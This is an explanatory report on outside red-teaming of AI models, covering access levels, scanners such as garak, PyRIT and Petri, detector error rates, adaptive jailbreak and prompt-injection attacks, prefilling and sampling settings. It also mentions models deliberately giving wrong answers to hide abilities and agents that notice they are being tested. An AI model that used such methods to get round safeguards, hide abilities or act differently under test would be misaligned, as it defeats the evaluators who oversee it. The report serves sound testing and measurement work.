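# Open weights, API access and independent red-teaming: what each level of access lets testers find

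## Vulnerability scanners and the levels of model access

In independent testing, people outside the company that built an AI model search it for flaws. They look for private data that leaks out of the model, dangerous abilities the developer may have missed, and output the developer has forbidden, such as working malware. Some testers write their inputs by hand, and others run software that sends thousands of inputs and scores the replies. What they can find depends on their access, meaning what the developer lets them see, change and know. A tester may have only the text box of a public chatbot, or she may have the model's files on her own machine and be able to read or alter every number in them. According to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party evaluators typically have access only to prompts and the model's answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026)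 reports that most evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

### What a model returns and what a product adds

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

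Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Testers often work with the logarithm of p(i), the log-probability, because adding the log-probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the log-probability of the whole sentence.

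A chatbot user sees only the sampled tokens and so misses much of the information in the model's probabilities. Suppose one model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 99.9 per cent and another gives it 70 per cent. A single try will most likely produce the same refusal from both, but the second model will start with a different word in about three tries out of ten.

A model computes its logits in many steps, using its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. Gradients measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a forbidden answer, would change if a weight or an activation were changed slightly. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples.

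Few people use the bare model. The company that deploys it adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see), filters (separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs) and often tools such as web search. Testing this whole system can give different results from testing the model alone. If the system refuses a request for a dangerous procedure, the model may be unable to describe the procedure, or it may be able to but have been trained to refuse. The system prompt may forbid the subject, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. These cases can look the same from outside, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a tester who can only send prompts cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

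The right target depends on the question. A bank that wants to know whether its customer chatbot is safe should test the whole chatbot, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for doing so from outside, because answers to real queries show how the system behaves in practice. Anyone judging a model whose weights will be public should test the model itself, since a person who downloads it can leave the filters out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its notation, writing the target as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ stands for the system prompt, the temperature and the other settings. Changing φ therefore changes the target, even if the weights stay the same.

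### Scanners, red teams and audits

Red-teaming, a term from military and security practice, means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its flaws. A vulnerability scanner automates part of that work. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the scanner of that name with Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. In garak, a "probe" sends prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure, a "buff" rewords or re-encodes those prompts before they reach the target, and a "detector" checks the replies for signs of that failure. The target can be a bare model or a finished dialogue system, even one that contains no language model.

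Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak with Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval and found that all four scanners pair attackers with evaluators and then produce a report. The attacker either replays stored prompts or has another language model write new ones. The evaluator either searches the reply for telltale strings or has another model judge it. Other scanners inspect a model's files or internals instead of conversing with it, so the tester needs access to those files or internals.

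An audit is broader than a scan. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the word for a formalised evaluation process that includes particular procedures such as benchmarks or red-teaming. A scan on its own is a list of suspected failures, which can serve as evidence in an audit.

How a developer releases a model largely determines what access outside testers have. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them. People often call such models open-source, but strictly that term means more than open weights, usually that the training code and some account of the data are available too. An API-only, or closed-weight, model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders' programs send it requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, all testers have the deepest access to the model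 itself without needing permission. They do not learn from that access what data went into training, what the developer's own tests found, or which filters run in the developer's product.

### From black box to white box

Casper and colleagues took their scale from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is unrestricted and covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. They place "de facto white-box" access just below this, where the tester can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from the scale and covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

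The scale matters because different testing methods need different levels of access. Hand-written attacks need only queries. Automated searches guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Attacks that follow gradients, attacks on the activations and attempts to interpret the model's internal mechanisms all need white-box or de facto white-box access. Examining the training data requires outside-the-box access, however much of the model a tester holds. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box testing alone is too weak for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box access as the necessary minimum, and as less risky for the developer than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, and the open question is when a tester needs more than the minimum.

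*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. It follows earlier work such as the "taxonomy of system access" in GovAI's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. The scheme has three dimensions: model access, on the scale from black-box to white-box; model information, which is what the developer discloses about training data, deployment, internal tests and safeguards; and the time evaluators have. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They fitted the levels to the wording on "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 business days.

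In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. A helpful-only variant lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, so a tester who writes her own decides what the model learns. Scaffolding is the software that runs a model as an agent.

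| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, chain of thought, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on custom data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
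| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics included, model specification, domains covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets, how the developer curated them, safety protections |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's permissions and tools | Configuration of tools and data connections, sampling settings | Architecture of the agent scaffolding |
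| Internal tests | Statements about internal test runs, including conflicting results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts, analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design of filters and refusal logic, performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

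AL1 is the lowest level on this scale, but a tester who received everything it lists would have good access by recent standards. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, two of the best-known outside evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The information at AL1 is also more than "minimal", their word for it, because it includes filter designs and performance figures that they grade elsewhere as "substantial". At the top of the scale, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They judged that every frontier company could provide AL2.

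Giving testers more in one respect only partly makes up for restricting them in another. Log-probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer samples, which helps a team that is short of time. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is very hard to find with prompts even for someone who has the whole training dataset, and a large set of internal reports is of little use to evaluators who have only five days to work.

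The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. In Charnock and colleagues' table, fine-tuning on custom data is grey-box, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function is white-box. This distinction fits practice, because a company can let testers upload examples and query the altered model without showing them any of its internal values. The rest of this report therefore counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues are not wholly consistent about the boundary. Their prose repeats the older definition, and their list of grey-box methods includes logits and some activations, which are missing from AL2.

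Other researchers use these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. This is nearly the opposite of what Casper and colleagues mean by the term. The defence think tank RUSI recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers, evaluators and policymakers settle on one taxonomy. Until they do, readers can learn very little from "grey-box" in a test report unless the report also lists what the testers could access.

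Neither scheme has a scale for the number of queries a tester may send or the computing power she can use. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied both along with model access in three simulated audits. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. Two of the three audits used small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, so the same trade-offs may not hold for a large language model, though they probably still depend on what the audit is trying to find out.

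### Success rates and the two kinds of error

The usual headline number of a scan is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), it is the standard metric across the literature. Somebody or something has to judge each reply, however, and judges err in two ways. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge marks as a successful attack. A false negative is a successful attack that the judge misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then on average

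measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless replies on the first system, against 90 and 30 per cent on the second. A buyer comparing the measured rates would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

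False positives distort results most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test run that reported a large number of successful attacks, but most were refusals that the scorer had counted because they quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that typical string-matching scorers catch about 90 per cent of real successes against modern models and wrongly flag about 30 per cent of failed attacks. If the true success rate were 5 per cent, such a scorer would report 33 per cent, and only about one in seven of its hits would be real. Brokman and colleagues labelled over a thousand replies by hand to check the evaluators in the late-2024 versions of four scanners, and the worst misjudged successful attacks 37 per cent of the time. Evaluators that used a language model did better than string matching.

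The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1 per cent if the tester takes one reply per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that the rate rises to 98 per cent if she takes 392 replies and counts the attempt as a success when at least one of them works.

Charnock and colleagues apply the same terms to whole evaluations, where a false negative is a dangerous capability that nobody detected and a false positive is an overestimate of what the model can do. Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, because it lets evaluators use methods that find behaviour that prompts don't reveal. More time and context help reduce both, since evaluators can rerun doubtful tests.

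If a scan of 1,000 prompts finds nothing and the judge missed no successes, the true success rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The result sets no limit for other kinds of prompt, which an attacker is free to use. Casper and colleagues note more generally that queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does. White-box methods cannot prove absence either, at least for models of any substantial size, but a search that finds nothing rules out more when testers can use gradients and fine-tuning.

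The same finding, "no dangerous capability found", can thus come from a week of prompting a filtered chatbot or from two months of fine-tuning a helpful-only model. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to state what access they had, whether the safeguards were on, and how much computing power, time and money they could spend. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties, on how fully each one disclosed this. Thirteen gave no information on access and resources, and seven gave a minimal amount.

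## What a scanner can test by sending prompts

A tester who can only send prompts and read the replies can run thousands of tests in an afternoon, and most vulnerability scanners need no deeper access. The results depend heavily on who or what writes the prompts and on how well the software detects bad replies.

### One probe in garak

garak reaches its target through a generator, which Derczynski and colleagues define broadly enough to include any software that takes text in and gives text back. A component called the harness sends the probes' prompts through the generator and passes the replies to the detectors.

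The probe for invented software packages illustrates the whole process without any harmful text. Chatbots sometimes write code that imports a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and upload malware under that name. Anyone who then installs the package the chatbot recommended gets the malware.

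Suppose the probe contains 50 ordinary programming requests. The tester names the target and the probe, and garak loads the probe's detectors. Because a model may answer differently on each try, the generator sends each request ten times, which is the default according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. garak logs the 500 replies as they arrive, and the detector then checks whether the packages in each program exist on PyPI. If 12 programs name a package that doesn't exist there, garak reports that 488 of 500 replies passed, a failure rate of 2.4 per cent, and marks the test as failed. It saves the 12 failures in a separate "hit log" for a person to read, and produces a web page that lists all the probes in the run, starting with those that found the most failures.

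Even this simple check can go wrong. Some real packages have one name on PyPI and another in the code that imports them, so a careless lookup would report them as invented. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup finds it and the dangerous reply passes. garak includes dummy targets that help catch such mistakes before a real scan. One always returns an empty reply, and it fails every test where the model should contradict a false claim. A real target that returned nothing because of a technical fault could look unsafe for the same reason.

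Most of garak's probes work through a fixed list of prompts, which Derczynski and colleagues admit can make an audit brittle. They therefore added an adaptive probe, in which a small language model converses with the target to provoke toxic language. In 2024 it drew toxic language from all seven models they tried, in anywhere from 1.0 per cent of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for the much weaker OPT 6.7B. NVIDIA still described this probe as a prototype in 2026.

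### PyRIT and Petri

Microsoft's PyRIT uses language models to write and judge attacks. In its multi-turn mode, as Brokman and colleagues describe it, the tester sets a goal, an attacker model sends a message, and the target replies. An evaluator model then decides whether the attack has reached the goal and, if not, whether to continue. Testers can rewrite the instructions for both the attacker and the evaluator, which makes PyRIT more adaptable to unusual targets than garak, but it takes more work to set up.

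With Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model also invents the scenario for the tester, then talks to the target over many turns. If the target is acting as an agent and tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result. This lets a tester examine how a model behaves as an office assistant, for example, without building an office system for it.

The realism of such a test depends on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with its own tool, also called ANCHOR, which connects its auditor to real command-line agents that carry out real actions. Targets refused in 20 to 79 per cent of Petri's tests and in none of ANCHOR's. Giving Petri the ANCHOR tasks and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap on Claude Haiku 4.5. ANCHOR's developers ran this comparison themselves. They had also fine-tuned their auditor for the job, so the comparison does not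 show how much of the difference came from the real tools.

Petri's findings also vary with what the auditor reads beforehand. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor with a codebase to consult sometimes brought out less of the behaviour it was looking for, and that transcripts of the target's earlier conduct gave no convincing benefit. Two teams that give the auditor different material could therefore run Petri on the same model and disagree about how badly it behaves.

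### What prompts can find and what they cannot rule out

Prompts work best for finding failures that show in the output, such as unsafe answers. What counts as unsafe depends on the operator's rules, and Derczynski and colleagues even say that a model without a policy has no failure mode.

A scanner can also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "agent hijacking" when the instructions push an agent into harmful actions. A tester can plant a harmless instruction and see whether the agent follows it. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, the main result comes directly from the record of executed tool calls, so no judge has to interpret a reply.

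A tester can easily confirm a data leak if she has put a made-up secret in the system prompt. It is harder to confirm that a model has leaked private text from its training data, because the model may have invented the text it seems to recite. She can search the web for the text, but if it was never public, she needs the training data or the developer's help to be sure.

A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. A million prompts that each try a different one cover a billionth of them. Real triggers may be easier to guess, but the tester cannot assume they are.

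A model that conceals an ability by giving a wrong answer on purpose can produce exactly the same text as one that does not know the right answer. Sending more prompts of the same kind may not tell the two apart.

A scanner is more likely to find a rare failure if it samples more replies. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, a scan of 10,000 replies has about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. A service that gives a million replies a day would produce it about ten times daily.

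Derczynski and colleagues say that garak cannot give comprehensive answers about a model's security, because nobody knows all the weaknesses of even one model. They also note that garak leaves out problems in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls.

### How often detectors are wrong

False alarms can outnumber real finds even with a detector far better than typical string matching. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are bad, and the detector catches 90 per cent of bad outputs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. It will flag 18 bad outputs and 49 good ones, 67 in all. The measured failure rate will be 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and only 27 per cent of the flags will be right. Reading the 67 flagged outputs by hand removes the false alarms, but two bad outputs remain among the 933 that the detector passed.

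A tester who knows the detector's error rates can rearrange the formula for the measured rate and correct the total:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the right answer. But when failures are rare, the correction is reliable only if she knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If she believed that the detector wrongly flagged 4 per cent of good outputs, she would estimate a true failure rate of 3.1 per cent, and if she believed 6 per cent, she would estimate 0.8 per cent.

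Brokman and colleagues found a 37 per cent miss rate in 2024, partly because the detectors used crude rules. One detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it marked as safe a reply in which the model said it was happy to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, repeated the exercise with a newer garak, 25 attack categories, three models and about 23,000 replies. They scored every reply with garak's own detectors, most of which follow fixed rules, and again with a language model as judge. The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 categories, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half. Another language model acted as referee for the 22 categories. By its verdicts, garak's detectors were right 72 per cent of the time and the language-model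 judge 89 per cent. The referee agreed with a human on 93 per cent of 200 sampled replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 17-point gap is probably real.

Erez and colleagues got the highest accuracy when they replaced 17 detectors with the language model. Replacing all of them was less accurate because fixed rules did better in four of the categories. The full replacement added only $5.25 to a scan that cost roughly $15, so price is a weak reason to keep a bad detector.

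*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the raw counts for several common detectors on the same set of replies. The researchers ran one attack on two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a human judged 48 of the 1,040 replies to be real successes. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Detector | Missed, out of 48 successes | Wrongly flagged, out of 992 other replies | Share of flags that were right |
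|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation did badly partly because it has no category for misinformation and partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It rated Llama 3 as the more vulnerable model. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 3 as the less vulnerable one, but its difference was not statistically significant after correction. The human labels showed almost no difference between the two models, though one person made them all, and someone else might have labelled some responses differently. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

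Automatic scoring can be wrong even when it is carefully validated. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a reply as a success only if it passes three automatic checks. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, these checks produced 2.3 per cent false positives and 23.6 per cent false negatives. The leaderboard calls a jailbreak, or way of getting past safeguards, "universal" if it works on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in a field. If those error rates held throughout, an attack that truly worked on 90 per cent of requests would score 69 per cent and would not be counted as universal. It would need to work on about 98 per cent to reach the threshold. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore likely to be too low.

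### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

Fixed test sets allow a fair comparison between models, but they lose value as developers learn what is in them, since a model may pass because it was trained on the test rather than because it is robust. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that were widely circulated, so they adapted published techniques instead of copying them.

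In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that adjust to each defence's responses. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as few as 1 per cent of the standard attacks in a benchmark, but they let through over 95 per cent of attacks refined by an automated search. Human attackers also broke every scenario in a competition with more than 500 participants.

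Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their figures therefore show what a determined attacker can do, and a typical one may be much less successful. They also advise testers to prefer methods that work on the text itself, because gradient-based ones are still unreliable. Much of the gain from adaptive testing is thus available to testers with only black-box access.

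Later work finds gaps of different sizes. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that looked strongest on fixed tests let through up to 50.0 per cent of adaptive attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests agents connected to office software, finds a gain from adaptivity of only 8.3 percentage points. Across its 215 scenarios and eight models, 64.8 per cent of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt. This is probably because AgentRedBench writes a new attack for each scenario, so even the first attempt is new to developers. Adaptivity probably matters most where a defence has learned to recognise known attacks.

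The skill of the person who chooses the tests also matters, even when the attacks don't adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of 67 techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same stock. They ran both sets through the providers' ordinary APIs in July 2026. The share of attacks that were universal against Grok 4.5 was 6.3 per cent for the random set and 77 per cent for the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8 and 46 per cent. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the study excluded adaptive attacks because of their cost, and Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The most important case, adaptive attacks on the two models that resisted both sets, therefore remains untested.

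A model may refuse a request at first but comply after a long conversation, so results can also depend on whether a test uses one turn or several. In human-labelled results from *FERRET* (2026), an automated red-teaming system succeeded in 27.4 per cent of 1,000 examples overall, against 6 per cent of the single-turn ones. *APort Vault* replayed each of its attacks in both forms and found that, at its harder levels, one family of attacks accounted for almost all of the multi-turn advantage. An average over many attacks can hide such differences between families.

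Long conversations are also harder to score, because the target may refuse the final request after giving useful pieces of the answer earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026) required three judges to agree and found that success rates fell, most of all for attacks originally scored by lenient judges. In *AMT-X* (2026), 97.6 to 100 per cent of attacks succeeded by a lenient standard, but the rate was 19 to 33 percentage points lower when a reply had to contain complete and workable detail. That study used only 42 attacks, and its strict rate varied by 12 points between repeat runs. A high multi-turn success rate is hard to interpret unless the report states how much harmful detail a reply needed to count as a success.

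### Seeing the reasoning and switching off the safeguards

Charnock and colleagues' AL1 includes the chain of thought, helpful-only models and control of the filters, which help a tester tell apart explanations of a model's behaviour that look identical from outside.

Suppose an agent in a Petri scenario declines to copy a confidential file, but remarks in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test. The refusal is then much weaker evidence of how the agent would act in real use. Visible reasoning can also expose a deliberately wrong answer, or harmful detail that the model worked out before it refused. A scanner that reads only the final reply misses all of this. Reasoning that shows no such signs doesn't rule these problems out, because a model can act on a consideration it never writes down, and some developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave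 out the relevant sentence.

Testers use a helpful-only model to measure ability. If a tester asks 100 questions about dangerous biology, the public model might refuse 95 and answer five correctly, while the helpful-only version attempts them all and gets 70 right. A tester with only the public model might mistake its refusals for a lack of knowledge. Someone who bypassed those refusals could obtain most of the knowledge measured in the helpful-only version. The tester still needs the public version to find out how hard the refusals are to bypass. The helpful-only result also doesn't rule out that the model is underperforming on purpose.

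Switching off the filters shows how much of a system's safety comes from the model itself. *IH-Challenge* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. In the study, 127 paid participants attacked versions of GPT-5-Mini and kept refining their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model. Their success rate fell to 11.7 per cent after the model was given extra training on which instructions to obey when they conflict, and to 7.1 per cent when an output monitor was added. The monitor stopped roughly four in ten of the attacks that would have beaten the trained model. A tester who saw only the last figure could not tell how much protection would remain if the monitor failed, or if another company used the model without it.

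Testers with separate access to a filter can also find that it is useless. In *AgentRedBench*, one commercial filter caught 9.8 per cent of attacks and blocked 13.6 per cent of harmless material.

Filters can even prevent a test from taking place. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's models because the company's API rejected the toxic prompts that garak's adaptive probe was writing. A customer of the whole service can count a rejected prompt as a success, but the rejection leaves testers without data on how the model would have replied. Counting it as a pass for the model would make the model look safer than the evidence supports.

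### Rate limits and unannounced updates

An API usually limits how many requests a customer may send per minute. At 60 requests a minute, a scan with 20,000 prompts and ten replies to each takes more than two days. The limit affects adaptive tests more, because each message depends on the previous reply and the tester can't send them all at once. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known automated attack that needs about 250,000 queries to produce one short piece of text. A developer may also suspend an account that sends so many suspicious requests.

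Limits on queries and money influence which tests people run. Timm and colleagues would have needed more than two million conversations to try all 1,500 attacks on all 360 harmful requests with four models, so they first tried each attack on a small sample and dropped the ones that did poorly. This is sensible, but it will probably eliminate attacks that work only on a few unusual requests.

The target may also change during testing. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers update deployed models, sometimes from one day to the next, and may not tell outsiders. A week-long scan can then mix results from two systems, and the tester may be unable to reproduce on Friday a failure she found on Monday. If the API offers a fixed version of the model, she can request it, although the filters around it may still change.

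She can also send the same control prompts at the start and the end. If 200 of them produce 20 failures the first time and 50 the second, the system has almost certainly changed. A rise from 20 to 26 could easily be chance, so this check catches only large changes.

A newer version of a model is not always safer. Timm and colleagues compared how Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 responded to the expert's set of universal jailbreaks. The number that worked for biology fell from ten to none, but the numbers for the other four fields stayed about the same or rose.

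## How sampling settings and token probabilities change a scan

Because each reply is sampled at random, two scans of the same model with the same prompts can produce different failure rates if one ran at a higher temperature. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which can sometimes let a tester learn from one call what would otherwise take hundreds.

### Temperature

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a forbidden request in only two ways: with a refusal, whose logit is 4, or with compliance, whose logit is 0. The softmax formula then gives

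p(comply) = exp(0) / (exp(4 / T) + exp(0)) = 1 / (exp(4 / T) + 1)

| Temperature T | Chance of compliance per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | None | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | About 8,900 |
| 1 | 1.8% | About 165 |
| 2 | 11.9% | About 24 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software picks the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The weights are the same in all four rows. A tester who scanned this model at temperature 0 would report that it never complied, but a customer who ran it at temperature 1 would get it to comply about once in 56 tries.

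Temperature affects every token of the answer, not only the first, so real models don't follow the example exactly. A high temperature makes a model more likely to start complying, but also more likely to become incoherent later in the answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Across all these runs, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, received at least two different verdicts from the judge, such as a refusal on one run and an answer on another. The range was 13 to 24 per cent at temperature 1 and 5 to 12 per cent at temperature 0, though some of the changes at 0 were errors by the judge. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, which Larsen thinks may reflect incoherent replies rather than better refusals.

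Two other studies found that failures rose with temperature by only a few percentage points. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured a failure rate of 5.5 per cent at temperature 0 and 7.6 per cent at temperature 1. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reported that the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-32B rose from 87.4 per cent under greedy decoding to 90.1 per cent at temperature 1. The effect on some requests is probably larger than these averages, because a model almost always refuses some requests and almost always answers others, and temperature matters most for the ones in between. In Larsen's data, 89 per cent of the requests for copyrighted text counted as unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

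### Other settings that a tester may or may not control

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. In the example at temperature 1, refusal alone has 98.2 per cent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 removes compliance. At temperature 2, refusal has only 88.1 per cent, so compliance stays in. A tester who reports the temperature but not the top-p has therefore left out a setting that can determine the result.

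A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens however unlikely they are. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) measured how often a time-limited search found a harmful answer that Llama 3.1 8B could give under each setting. With top-k, the search succeeded for more than 90 per cent of requests at every value tried, notably more often than with top-p. Top-k brings out harmful answers that the model would rarely give, so a high success rate with top-k does not mean ordinary users will often see them.

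A tester running a model on her own machine can usually reproduce a failure exactly by reusing the same hardware, settings and seed (the starting number for the random number generator). A hosted model's output may vary even at temperature 0. One reason, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), is that the provider processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly affect the logits. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

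The system prompt changes the logits themselves. If a stricter system prompt widened the logit gap in the example from 4 to 7, the chance of compliance at temperature 1 would fall from 1.8 to 0.09 per cent. A tester can often write her own system prompt through a developer's API, but in a finished chatbot she has to use the operator's.

Some interfaces also let the tester prefill an answer by writing its first words, which the model then continues. A refusal often depends on those first words. In the example, the model's tendency to refuse lies entirely in which opening it generates, so prefilling a compliant opening removes that tendency. Prefilling shows what the model would do once it had begun to comply. This is useful for judging an open-weight model, since anyone who runs one can prefill its answers. For a chatbot whose users can't prefill, the same result overstates the risk and mainly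 shows how much depends on the first few tokens.

### Repeated tries

If each try has the same chance p of producing a failure, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure with a probability of 0.001 per try shows up in ten tries only about 1 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, a tester needs about 3,000 tries, or roughly 3 / p for a failure with probability p. A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 has a strong refusal rate by any ordinary benchmark, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can ask 3,000 times at little cost.

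The formula gives badly wrong results when people put an average failure rate into it. Suppose a model always answers one request out of 100 and always refuses the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1 per cent, so the formula predicts that the model would answer 63 of the requests if each were tried 100 times. It would still answer only one. The tester has to estimate p for each request separately, apply the formula to each estimate, and then average the results.

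Repeats also have to be real repeats. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a perfectly greedy model amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that only two things can make the tries differ: randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt, or randomness in the target or its defences. It also gives an exact formula for results that a tester has already stored. If M saved replies to a request include k failures, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one is

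1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two failures among 100 saved replies, a selection of ten contains at least one 19 per cent of the time. A tester can thus run one large scan and calculate from it what a smaller one would have found, without sending more requests.

Most benchmarks take only one or a few replies per prompt. Larsen found that single replies from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Broadwater found that four models, including GPT-4o, looked similar with three or fewer samples per prompt but differed substantially with 20 to 100.

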